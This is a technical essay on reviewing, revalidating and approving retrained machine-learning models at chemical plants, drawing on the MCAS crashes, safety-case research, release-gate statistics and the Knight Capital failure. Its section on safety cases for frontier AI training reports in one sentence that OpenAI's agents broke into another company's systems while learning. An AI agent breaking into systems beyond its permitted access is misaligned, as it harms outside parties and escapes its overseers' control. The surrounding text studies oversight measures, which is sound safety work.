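On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, bad data from the same type of sensor contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

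People disagree about how much the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew about the changes to MCAS. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents about the changes, including the system's greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" about the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had observed it during flight tests. Both accounts could be largely true, because individual officials can know about a change while the documents that others rely on still describe the old design. An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated some of these documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, to cover low speeds.

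The case suggests that following a change procedure is not enough. A later Inspector General's review, reported by HSToday, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limits in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The international panel thought that the FAA's rule for changed aircraft worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, their interaction with other systems, or human factors. The panel also found, according to Reuters, that nobody had evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents.

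Some of Boeing's own engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated activations, another engineer wrote that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety problem. Boeing's experts decided that crews could manage with familiar techniques. In September 2019 the NTSB reported on such assumptions and on how pilots cope with several alerts at once, and made seven recommendations to the FAA.

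The nearest equivalent at a chemical plant is the earlier example of raising a controller's valve limit from 60 to 80 per cent. The engineer proposing this would probably have good reasons, as Boeing's engineers did. The reviewer's job is to find every earlier assessment that assumed a limit of 60 per cent.

### Finding the evidence that a change invalidates

A safety case can make it easier to find the hazards of a model change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and evidence and assumptions at the bottom. After a change, reviewers need to find out which evidence and assumptions no longer hold.

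Cheng, Doan and colleagues automated part of this search in a project by the Fraunhofer research institute and Siemens, described in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022). Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when a vision model detects an obstacle. If the model detects an obstacle that isn't there, the vehicle stops unnecessarily. The safety case treats this as harmless on the assumption that whatever is following keeps at least its own braking distance behind. The researchers wrote that assumption as a logical formula and tagged it with terms such as "rear-agent" and "braking distance".

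Suppose the factory brings in heavier vehicles that take longer to stop. An engineer searches for "braking distance", and the software lists every item in the safety case tagged with that term. If an item is a formula, the software can recalculate it with the new numbers and mark it valid or invalid. Sometimes the calculation shows a change does no harm. For instance, a higher camera frame rate only shortens the distance the vehicle travels before it stops.

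The paper divides changes into three levels. If every item remains valid, engineers update the stored values, though they may still need to repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some items fail, engineers try to make them valid again, for example by collecting more data. People have to rewrite the argument if it no longer fits the system.

Cheng and colleagues built a working prototype with a database and a display that turns invalid evidence red. They did not measure how many invalid items it finds or misses, compare it with an experienced engineer, or try it on a model in regular service. The search also depends on the tags, so a search for the stabiliser's limit would have missed any assessment that nobody had tagged as relying on it.

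For the hypothetical reactor, a search for the controller's version number would return every test of the old version. Evidence about the pumps and emergency valves would remain valid, except where it relied on the old demand rate. The reviewers would then know what to redo, but not whether the new version is safe.

A further difficulty is that test scores and accident rates are often unconnected in a safety case. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give an example from earlier work on driverless cars. One claim limited the number of crashes per million miles, another said that the vision model correctly identified traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, and nothing showed how the second affected the first. Their solution is to list the situations in which particular errors would be dangerous and to give each a probability. Adapted to a plant, the accident rate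 would be

$$A = \sum_i s_i\,m_i\,h_i$$

where $s_i$ is how often situation $i$ arises, $m_i$ is the chance that the model gives a dangerous series of outputs in it, and $h_i$ is the chance that harm follows.

Salay and colleagues claim that such an argument keeps its structure when engineers replace the model, and that they mainly have to measure the $m_i$ again. They worked through a detailed case study of a car's perception system. The method is harder to apply to a controller, because a controller also affects which situations arise. A version that runs the reactor closer to its limit would also raise some of the $s_i$. Like the HAZOP, the sum includes only situations that somebody has listed.

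### Scaling the review to the change

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) says that current practice would require redoing the whole safety case after every retraining. That would be the cautious choice, but the paper proposes repeating only the stages that a change affects. These stages come from a six-stage method that the same University of York group had developed earlier for building safety cases for machine-learning components.

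Their process starts before the system goes into service, when engineers identify the conditions that would invalidate the safety case and build a monitor for each. For example, if a speech-recognition model learned only from adult voices, a monitor should detect other voices. The reactor's equivalent would be an alert when the cooling water rises above 14°C.

When a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to change the model, people assess the effect on the safety case and record their reasons. The York group does not expect software to do this, because the assessment requires understanding both the safety case and the reason for the monitor. The assessors may restrict how the system operates instead of retraining the model. If they retrain it, they should choose a method that limits the checking needed afterwards. Transfer learning, for example, keeps large parts of a neural network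 fixed and trains only the remaining layers on new data, so the evidence about the fixed parts and the old data might still be valid.

The word "might" matters because the later layers determine what the network does with the output of the fixed ones, so changing them can alter every decision. A different random start to the last stage of training was enough to do this to the eye-disease models described earlier. Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring models that learn in steps. Their paper sets out a concept with short examples but no trial.

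Until someone tests such a strategy, it is safer to decide how thorough a review should be by sorting models by the worst harm they could cause, as suggested earlier, than by measuring how much of a model has changed.

### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies have begun to consider similar reviews for their models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. The review would then take place before or during training, whereas a plant would normally review a model after training and before installing it. Reviewing earlier makes sense because OpenAI's models can act on computers while they are still learning, and in July its agents broke into the systems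 of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Parts of the proposal resemble management of change. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone other than the safety case's author must look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Any of the senior reviewers can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. This step is the same idea as the Fraunhofer query but adds a decision to stop.

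In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that, by its own account, it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before advancing to each new stage. In September it had called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

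## Revalidation and what tests can show

A hazard review lists situations that a retrained model has to handle. Revalidation means showing that the new version handles them and still meets the plant's other safety and performance requirements. Engineers can compare the new version with the old one on recorded data, in a simulator, or side by side on the live plant. These tests find common faults quickly, but engineers need a great many trials to learn anything about rare ones.

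### Comparing the new version with the old

The easiest test to run uses held-out data, which are records that engineers kept out of the training set. Engineers give both versions the same inputs and compare their answers with what happened. This works well for a model that makes predictions. If it forecasts a product's purity, the laboratory's later measurement shows how wrong the forecast was. Using the same cases for both versions also lets engineers count negative flips, which a comparison of two average scores would hide.

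Plant readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so if software picks the test records at random, the model will have trained on a close copy of almost every one. It is better to test on whole weeks held out of training, including some with start-ups and upsets.

In a simulator, the new version acts on a simulated plant that responds to it. Engineers can test how it handles pump failures and runaway temperatures that nobody would stage on real equipment. The results are only as reliable as the simulator, as the Darmstadt heating trial showed.

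In shadow mode, the new version runs on live readings without acting on them. This can reveal practical faults, such as a sensor that reports in different units or a calculation that takes too long. Engineers can also look at the moments when the old and new versions disagreed most.

A shadow trial can only cover what happens while it runs. If a plant has four serious upsets a year, at random times, a one-month trial has about a 72 per cent chance of including none.

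### Why recorded data cannot fully test a controller

A controller's actions change the readings it receives next. Plant records contain the readings that followed the old controller's actions, so engineers cannot tell from them what readings different actions would have produced.

A simple invented example shows how misleading this can be. Let $x_t$ be the distance of a vessel's level from its target, in percentage points, and let $u_t$ be the change in level that the controller produces each minute:

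$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$$

The old controller uses $u_t = -0.5\,x_t$, so it halves the error every minute. The retrained one uses $u_t = -2.2\,x_t$, which gives

$$x_{t+1} = -1.2\,x_t$$

If the level starts 1 point above its target, it swings to 1.2 points below, then 1.44 above. After ten minutes it is 6.2 points off, and the swings are still growing.

Suppose engineers test the new controller on old records, in which the level was never more than 1 point from the target. Every move it calculates is in the right direction and none exceeds 2.2 points, so it may seem merely quick to respond. The swings don't appear, because the old controller was moving the valve. Shadow mode would be falsely reassuring for the same reason.

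A good simulator would expose the fault within minutes. But if the simulator understates the valve's effect by a fifth, the error follows $x_{t+1} = -0.76\,x_t$ and the swings die away, so the test misses the fault. Engineers could still catch it by repeating the test with the valve's effect 20 per cent stronger, which is why it helps to vary a simulator's assumptions as well as its scenarios.

Statisticians can learn a little more from old records by using only the stretches in which the old controller happened to do what the new one would have done. Long stretches of this kind are rare. If the two controllers agree on 90 per cent of moves, independently each time, they will agree on 100 moves in a row about once in 38,000 attempts.

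The new version therefore has to move the valve at some point. The band described earlier, which keeps a learning controller's output close to that of an approved one, can make the first trial safer. In this example, a band of 1 point would hold the swings to about two-thirds of a point either side of the target. Operators could see that something was wrong while the level stayed well inside its limits.

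### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a new version goes through $n$ independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, engineers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

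In a simulator, 30,000 one-minute trials take 500 hours on one computer, or 5 hours on 100 computers. On a real plant, a trial might be a start-up, which may happen only a few times a year. Thousands of readings from one quiet afternoon do not count as thousands of trials, because they all come from much the same situation.

The same arithmetic applies to running time. The learned controller at Yokkaichi ran for 840 hours in its first trial. If it had no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 840 hours, or one every 12 days. The controller was probably much better than that, but the trial alone could not prove it. A plant would need to run a controller for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure to show by testing that it meets the IEC 61511 figure of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

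Weekly retraining makes this harder, since each version runs for only 168 hours before the next replaces it. Engineers could add up the hours of successive versions if they had good reason to think the versions behaved alike in the situations that matter, but the experiments on underspecification suggest they should not assume this. For rare, dangerous failures, a plant therefore has to rely mainly on its limits and its safety instrumented system, whose reliability does not depend on which version is running.

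### A release gate that runs every week

Any gate that scores a model on a sample of cases will sometimes pass a bad one by luck. Suppose a gate wrongly passes an unacceptable model 5 per cent of the time. If a pipeline submits 52 independent unacceptable candidates in a year, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93$$

This is a worst case, because most candidates would presumably be acceptable. If only one in ten is unacceptable, the chance falls to about 23 per cent, which is still high for a plant. To reduce the worst case to 5 per cent, the gate would have to wrongly pass no more than about one bad model in 1,000. That requires either many more test cases or a stricter threshold, which would also reject more good models.

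If a pipeline responds to each failed test by retraining with a new random seed, an unacceptable type of model has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The log should therefore record every failed attempt, because a single pass is weak evidence without that record.

Reusing one test set causes a related problem. If 20 versions of a model are all truly 90 per cent accurate and make independent errors on the same 1,000 test cases, the best of them will score about 91.8 per cent on average. A team that picks that version will believe it has gained almost 2 points. If the team then adjusts its pipeline to match what that version did, it is slowly fitting its models to those 1,000 cases, even though no model was trained on them.

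The safest remedy is to test each candidate on new data. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, use only data collected after the candidate was ready. They also mention methods from machine-learning competitions that limit the damage when many entrants submit models against the same test data. Those methods cannot be used to judge an update that adds a previously unmeasured input, so they would not help when a plant fits a new sensor and retrains the model to use it. New data also has a drawback for a plant, because a week of it may contain no upsets. One compromise is to test normal running on new data and upsets on a protected set of simulations, and to limit how often anyone sees the scores.

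### Cumulative decline

A release gate has to allow for some random variation, so it may accept a version that scores slightly worse than the last. Suppose it allows a loss of 2 points each time. After ten updates a model that began at 95 per cent could be at 75, and every update would have passed. If $s_k$ is the score of version $k$ and $\tau$ is the permitted loss, comparison with the previous version guarantees only that

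$$s_k \ge s_0 - k\,\tau$$

If each update is compared with the first version and the scores are accurate, the score can never fall below 93 per cent, however many updates there are.

Drug researchers call this gradual loss "bio-creep". It can happen when they accept a new drug because it is not much worse than the existing one, then use it as the standard for the next. Feng and colleagues studied whether bio-creep would also occur in medical software that its maker keeps updating. In their scheme, an update is acceptable if no measure of performance falls by more than a set margin and at least one measure improves. This rule alone does not prevent decline, because a model could lose 2 points on one measure with every update while improving slightly on another.

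They compared several approval policies in simulations. The Reset policy requires each candidate to be acceptable compared with the version now in use, while Baseline uses the first approved version as the comparison. Both use the same error rate for every test, however many tests there are. Bio-creep occurred regularly under the simple policies that gave no guarantee about their overall error rate, including Reset and Baseline.

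Baseline is in that group even though it uses a fixed reference. The fixed reference only stops the permitted losses from adding up, and each repeated test still has a chance of passing a bad model. Under Baseline, a model that has gained 10 points can also lose them all again and still pass.

Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that control errors over the whole series. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits the proportions of bad approvals and of bad benchmarks for later comparisons. Both use a technique called alpha-investing, in which each test uses up some of the permitted error and each successful approval restores part of it. In the simulations, the policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates that the simpler policies would have.

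*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the error control in that result holds only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. Plants often retrain models because conditions have changed. They would most want the guarantee then, but that is when it is weakest.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software for deciding whether retrained medical models may go into use. In one of its two tests, researchers scored successive versions of a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, using the same 200 patients each time. Version 7 scored 0.742 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. The software allowed no loss and rejected all five. If it had allowed a loss of 0.019 from the last approved version, it would have approved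 all five, for a total loss of 0.044, but if it had measured the same allowance from version 7, it would have approved only the first.

But the rejected versions may not have been worse overall. From version 7 onwards, the training data included scans taken before surgery. The 200 test patients had all been scanned after treatment, so the fixed test could not measure how well the model handled the new scans. Scores on the incoming batches of pre-operative scans rose from 0.892 for version 7 to 0.931 for version 11. A plant that changed its catalyst could have the same problem, with a gate rejecting every model that adapted to the new catalyst.

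The plant can get round this by keeping the first approved model, not just its score, and running it beside the candidate on new data. It would also need an absolute minimum score, because the first model may perform badly on the changed plant and would then be a very low standard for comparison.

### AEGIS and the eleven sepsis models

The other AEGIS test used a model that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive-care records. It is worth examining closely because Afdideh and colleagues published the rules and the scores, so readers can check one against the other. After each retraining, the software tests the new version on the same 4,067 patients and applies the first of these rules that fits:

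1. Reject the version if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, if its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly clears) is below 0.60, or if its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or if there is a concern about fairness or explainability.
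4. Otherwise approve it.

The drift score is the proportion of 34 monitored features whose distribution has changed significantly. A separate alarm for the model already in use sounds if that model does badly on the newest data or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting data from hospital A | 0.723 | 0.000 | Approve |
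| 1 to 5 | Ordinary batches from hospital A | 0.742 to 0.753 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from hospital A, half from hospital B | 0.809 | 0.412 | Approve with extra monitoring |
| 7 | Clean batch from hospital A | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with grossly distorted readings | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean batch from hospital A | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve |
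| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted readings and diagnoses | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

Version 7 went to review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below that of version 0. Version 8's sensitivity was 0.026 below, yet the software approved it. The published rules do not explain the approval, since rule 2 should have sent version 8 to review too. Elsewhere in the article, Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the rules without the alarm would have sent it to review, and they attribute the approval to the alarm channel "with gold-standard deferral". The main article does not define that phrase. It may mean that the software suspends the comparison with the first model when the alarm sounds.

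The confidence figures fit this reading. The researchers resampled the test patients 1,000 times. Version 7 received the same decision in only 59 per cent of the resamples, which is understandable for a borderline case. Version 8 received it in at least 93 per cent, which is hard to explain if the comparison was still being applied. If sepsis was as common among the test patients as in the first training set, the two versions differed by about two patients.

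Afdideh and colleagues argue that danger to the existing model strengthens the case for installing a new one. At a plant, it would be safer to do the opposite and stop automatic replacement until someone has investigated, because readings as strange as those in version 8's batch are more likely to come from a broken instrument than from a real change in the process. Rule 3 has a similar gap, because a drift score of 1.000 is too high to trigger extra monitoring of the new version.

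The choice of reference also matters. Version 0 was the weakest of the first six models, so a later version could fall 4.5 points below version 5 before triggering rule 2. The choice of measure matters even more. Version 10 missed more than half of the sepsis cases, but its ROC-AUC, a common score for how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.912, compared with 0.922 for version 0. A gate that checked only that score would probably have passed it. The software also added every batch to the training set whether or not the model passed, so rejecting version 10 would not have removed the corrupted records from the training set for version 11.

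The researchers designed the data for versions 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, and they say this checks the logic of the rules, not the ability to detect real problems. They ran a separate test of detection to see whether the drift score could distinguish real patients in hospital B from those in hospital A. They drew 100 batches from each hospital at several sizes.

| Patients per batch | ROC-AUC of the drift score | Hospital B batches above the 0.30 threshold |
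|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |

With 100 patients, the drift score separated the two hospitals perfectly, but the average score for hospital B was only 0.153, about half the threshold, so the detector raised no flag. A plant that borrowed a drift threshold from a larger data set could miss a detectable difference in the same way.

There were no false alarms in 100 batches from hospital A. By the 3/$n$ rule, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would mean one or two false alarms a year for a weekly check. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers drew the batches repeatedly from the same pool of patients.

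The drift score also measures each feature separately and covers only the model's inputs. It would miss two readings that each stay in their normal range but stop moving together. It would also miss an ageing catalyst if the temperatures and flows stayed the same but produced a different result. Afdideh and colleagues list both limits, and note that nobody has yet tried the system in live use.

### Validating an update while the controller runs

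The AEGIS models only give advice. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) puts a release gate inside a control loop, though so far only in simulation. A digital twin is a virtual model that engineers keep updating to match a physical system. In this paper, the twin is a neural network that predicts how the system will respond, and a conventional optimiser uses its predictions to choose each action.

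When the software detects that the system has changed, it collects new data and retrains a spare copy of the network. It then collects a separate batch of data and compares both networks' predictions on it while the old network stays in control. The spare takes over only if a statistical test shows, at the 5 per cent level, that its errors are lower. If the spare fails, the software retrains it with more data. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and call for a person. Limiting the attempts is sensible because an update that brought no improvement would have about a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

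In the first experiment, the simulated system changed at step 200. The software detected the change at step 207 and installed the new network at step 356. The controller therefore used an outdated model for 156 steps, most of them spent gathering data. The drift detector then took another 700 steps to recalibrate. Chen and colleagues assume that big changes do not follow one another quickly, and a plant's operators would have to check whether that is true of their plant.

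The wait measurably worsened control. Over 30 simulated runs, two methods that updated part of the network at every step without validation generally followed the target more closely and broke the limits less often than the validated methods. But a method that updated the whole network at every step did worst of the updating methods. Validation made little difference to prediction accuracy. It helped mainly when the software retrained the whole network in batches, where control was much more erratic without the test.

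The second experiment simulated a metal 3D printer, in which a laser melts steel and a controller tries to keep the molten pool from becoming too deep. Partway through, the properties of the steel changed. With no updating, the pool was too deep in 46 per cent of the time steps. Updating at every step reduced this to 18 per cent, and validated updating reduced it to 15.5 per cent. The controller was supposed to stay within the depth limit with at least 95 per cent probability, so even with validated updating it exceeded the limit about three times as often as allowed.

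The gate also tests predictions, not control. Both networks predict the results of actions that the old one helped to choose, so this is a form of shadow mode and has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues note that better local predictions do not necessarily lead to steadier control. A plant could reduce the harm from waiting by handing over to a conventional controller as soon as it detects a change, which would also give a person time to review the update.

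### Certifying a region instead of a version

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to avoid testing each version from scratch. They work out in advance how far a model's parameters can move before it might stop meeting a requirement, then keep every update inside that region. In their notation, $\theta$ is a set of parameters, $\phi$ is a score for which lower is better, and $\delta$ is the worst acceptable average. A region $T$ around the original parameters is certified if

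$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T$$

where the average is over the inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ of the original task. In their experiments $\phi$ is the error rate, so $\delta = 0.05$ would mean at least 95 per cent accuracy.

Finding the largest such region exactly is too hard, so the method considers only simple shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives every parameter a lowest and a highest value. The algorithm calculates a guaranteed bound on how badly any model in the box could perform. It alternates between enlarging the box and penalising it when the bound breaks the requirement, until it has a large box that meets the requirement.

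A small invented model shows how the bound works. Suppose its output is $w_1 a + w_2 b$, the box limits $w_1$ to between 0.8 and 1.2 and $w_2$ to between −0.1 and 0.3, and one test case has $a = 10$ and $b = 5$. The lowest possible output is $0.8 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 5 = 7.5$. If the correct decision requires an output of at least 7, every model in the box gets this case right, so there is no need to test each one.

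Suppose retraining produces $w_1 = 1.3$ and $w_2 = 0.2$. This point is outside the box, so the software projects it onto the box, moving it to the nearest point inside. This cuts $w_1$ to 1.2 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the new weights. It also prevents cumulative decline, because a hundred successive updates in the same box all meet the same requirement.

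This guarantee is the closest thing so far to a design specification that could make a retrained model a replacement in kind, at least for the property it certifies. But it covers only the old task, and the projected model may do poorly on the new data that prompted the retraining. If each new task adds its own region, later updates have to stay where all the regions overlap, which increasingly limits what the model can learn. The guarantee also has a small probability of being wrong, because engineers estimate the average error from a finite sample, and even a correct limit on average error permits negative flips.

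Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on standard benchmarks, including handwritten digits, small photographs, hate-speech detection and adapting a language model to other languages. They report that it matched or beat the usual ways of preventing a model from forgetting, which offer no guarantee. All of these tasks have a correct answer for each input. To certify the vessel controller from the earlier example, engineers would need a requirement covering many steps, such as that the swings must die away, and a bound that held while the controller's actions changed its inputs.

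## Authorisation, start-up checks and the record

Under management of change, someone must authorise a retrained model before it enters service, check that the plant is ready to run it, and keep a record. An automated pipeline can do a version of these steps without a person. The release gate passes the model, the deployment software installs it, and the model registry logs it.

### What a named approver adds

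An approver can use information that the gate lacks. A production manager may know that the plant will switch to a different feedstock on Thursday, or that a backup pump is out for repair, and can postpone the update. The approver also has a reason to ask questions before approving the update, because they will have to answer for the decision.

Authorisation helps only if the approver checks something the gate did not. In the earlier example of a weekly pipeline with one unacceptable candidate in ten, the chance of at least one bad model getting through in a year was about 23 per cent. An approver who only read the gate's score before signing would not change that figure, while one who independently caught half of the bad models that passed the gate would cut it to about 12 per cent.

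This approver would also see a bad model only about once every four years, after approving some 180 good ones, and so would get little practice at refusing one.

People also tend to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount evidence against them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

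The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated and made many errors, so these percentages may not apply to real products.

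The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. The radiologists were also experts, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers in the experiment.

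The person who approves a change at a plant has a stake in the decision but can't easily check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify, and that explanations of the output do not reliably help. A radiologist can at least look at the mammogram again, but someone approving a retrained model would learn nothing from looking at its parameters. They need material they can judge, such as the situations in which the old and new versions act most differently.

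To stop approval becoming a formality, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have enough time. It also recommends auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. At a plant, the approver could write down what the new version has to handle that month before seeing its score. Managers could also test approvers by occasionally submitting a version with a known fault, with the installation step disabled. If an approver signed four of these in a row, managers would know that the sign-off was not catching faults.

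Many regulators require someone other than the author to approve a change, which DORA calls segregation of duties. A scheduled retraining has no author in the usual sense, but the engineer who chose the gate's threshold comes closest and should not be the only approver. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) draws on nearly 25 years of inspecting plants for insurers. He thinks a refinery manager need not sign every change but may need to sign some, depending on how complex the change is and the type of safety review.

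### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one of eight servers during a software update. It involved no machine learning, but a start-up check could have caught the mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the case in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. It also reused the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg.

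Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to the eighth server. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review.

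On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that held these positions, but exceeding it did not stop the orders.

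From about 8.01 that morning until the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server and averted the loss. That seems right, although a second technician could have made the same mistake, and an automatic comparison of all eight servers would have been more reliable. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

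Knight did have sign-offs at a higher level. In March 2012 its chief executive signed an annual certificate that was supposed to confirm that the firm's risk controls complied with the SEC's rule. Because of a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. A report with signed statements from eight senior employees contained a similar error. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate had never considered whether SMARS might malfunction.

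### Checking what is running

A pre-startup safety review for a model would confirm, before the model controls anything, that:

- every machine runs the approved version, including any standby computer;
- no machine can start an old version by accident;
- the output limits work, which an engineer can test by requesting a value beyond them and watching the signal stop at the limit;
- operators can switch to the fallback controller and back;
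- the operators on every shift know what has changed.

Software can do the version check by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in a file changes. It compares the hash on each machine with the one on the approval. The check should also cover the code that prepares sensor readings and the file that sets the limits, because either can change the controller's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

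The check has to cover every machine. Inspecting one of Knight's eight servers at random would have had a one in eight chance of finding the faulty one. The check also has to examine what is installed on each machine, because a deployment log may show only what the software tried to install. Clarke similarly recommends that staff walk along the pipes to confirm that the pipes match the drawings.

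A weekly pipeline could run the hash check at every update. Retraining does not alter the limits or the fallback, so engineers can test those less often, perhaps every few months and whenever someone changes them.

Informing operators is harder to automate. If a weekly message told them only that version 47 had replaced version 46, or 48 had replaced 47, they would probably come to ignore it, as Knight's staff ignored their emails. It would help more to tell them what has changed, for example that the new version holds the vessel 5 per cent fuller and opens the valve sooner when the feed rises. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly notes that emergency buttons offer little protection if the operator lacks the information, training or time to use them. It also recommends continuing to monitor the conditions behind a start-up approval while the system runs.

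### An emergency retrain

Some changes cannot wait for the usual approval. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Management of Change* (2001) advises companies to apply the procedure to operational deviations as well as to planned changes. Suppose the instrument that measures product purity fails on a Saturday night and a replacement will take three weeks to arrive. An engineer wants to retrain the controller to work without purity readings.

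The shift manager should first ask whether the conventional controller could run the unit for three weeks. If not, someone has to be able to approve the retraining that night. Clarke warns that staff may avoid the procedure at weekends if only the plant manager can sign. He wants plants to define in advance who can approve an emergency change and what they can allow, and to return to normal approval, usually within 24 hours.

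The approval also needs an expiry date, because temporary changes tend to become permanent. In Clarke's experience, the limit is typically 30 days, and some companies allow one or two extensions, each with its own risk assessment. He no longer considers a change temporary after three months. He also suggests counting overdue temporary changes to measure how well the procedure works.

If an expiry date is attached to version 48 and an automated pipeline produces version 49 a week later, the limit may no longer apply, even though the instrument is still missing. The date should therefore be attached to the missing instrument and apply to every version trained without it.

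The software should not swap models automatically when the date arrives, because the plant might be in the middle of an upset. It could warn staff a few days ahead so that they can switch during steady running. OSHA expects plants to return equipment and procedures to their original condition after a temporary change. For a model, that should include deciding whether the three weeks of data without purity readings belong in later training sets.

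*Temporary Management of Change*, a conference paper, goes further and proposes treating every change as temporary. A company would approve a change only if the risk was acceptable for as long as the change had to last. This approach suits learned controllers well. For example, approval for the hypothetical reactor controller trained on winter data could have expired when the cooling water passed 14°C.

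### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a new version gains authority in steps. At a plant, the model could advise at first, then move the valve within a narrow band, and only later use the full range. A site with six similar furnaces could start with one.

A rollout stage, like a shadow trial, can miss faults that its conditions do not trigger. Knight spread its installation over several days, but the stock exchange programme did not start until 1 August, so probably no orders on the earlier days would have activated Power Peg.

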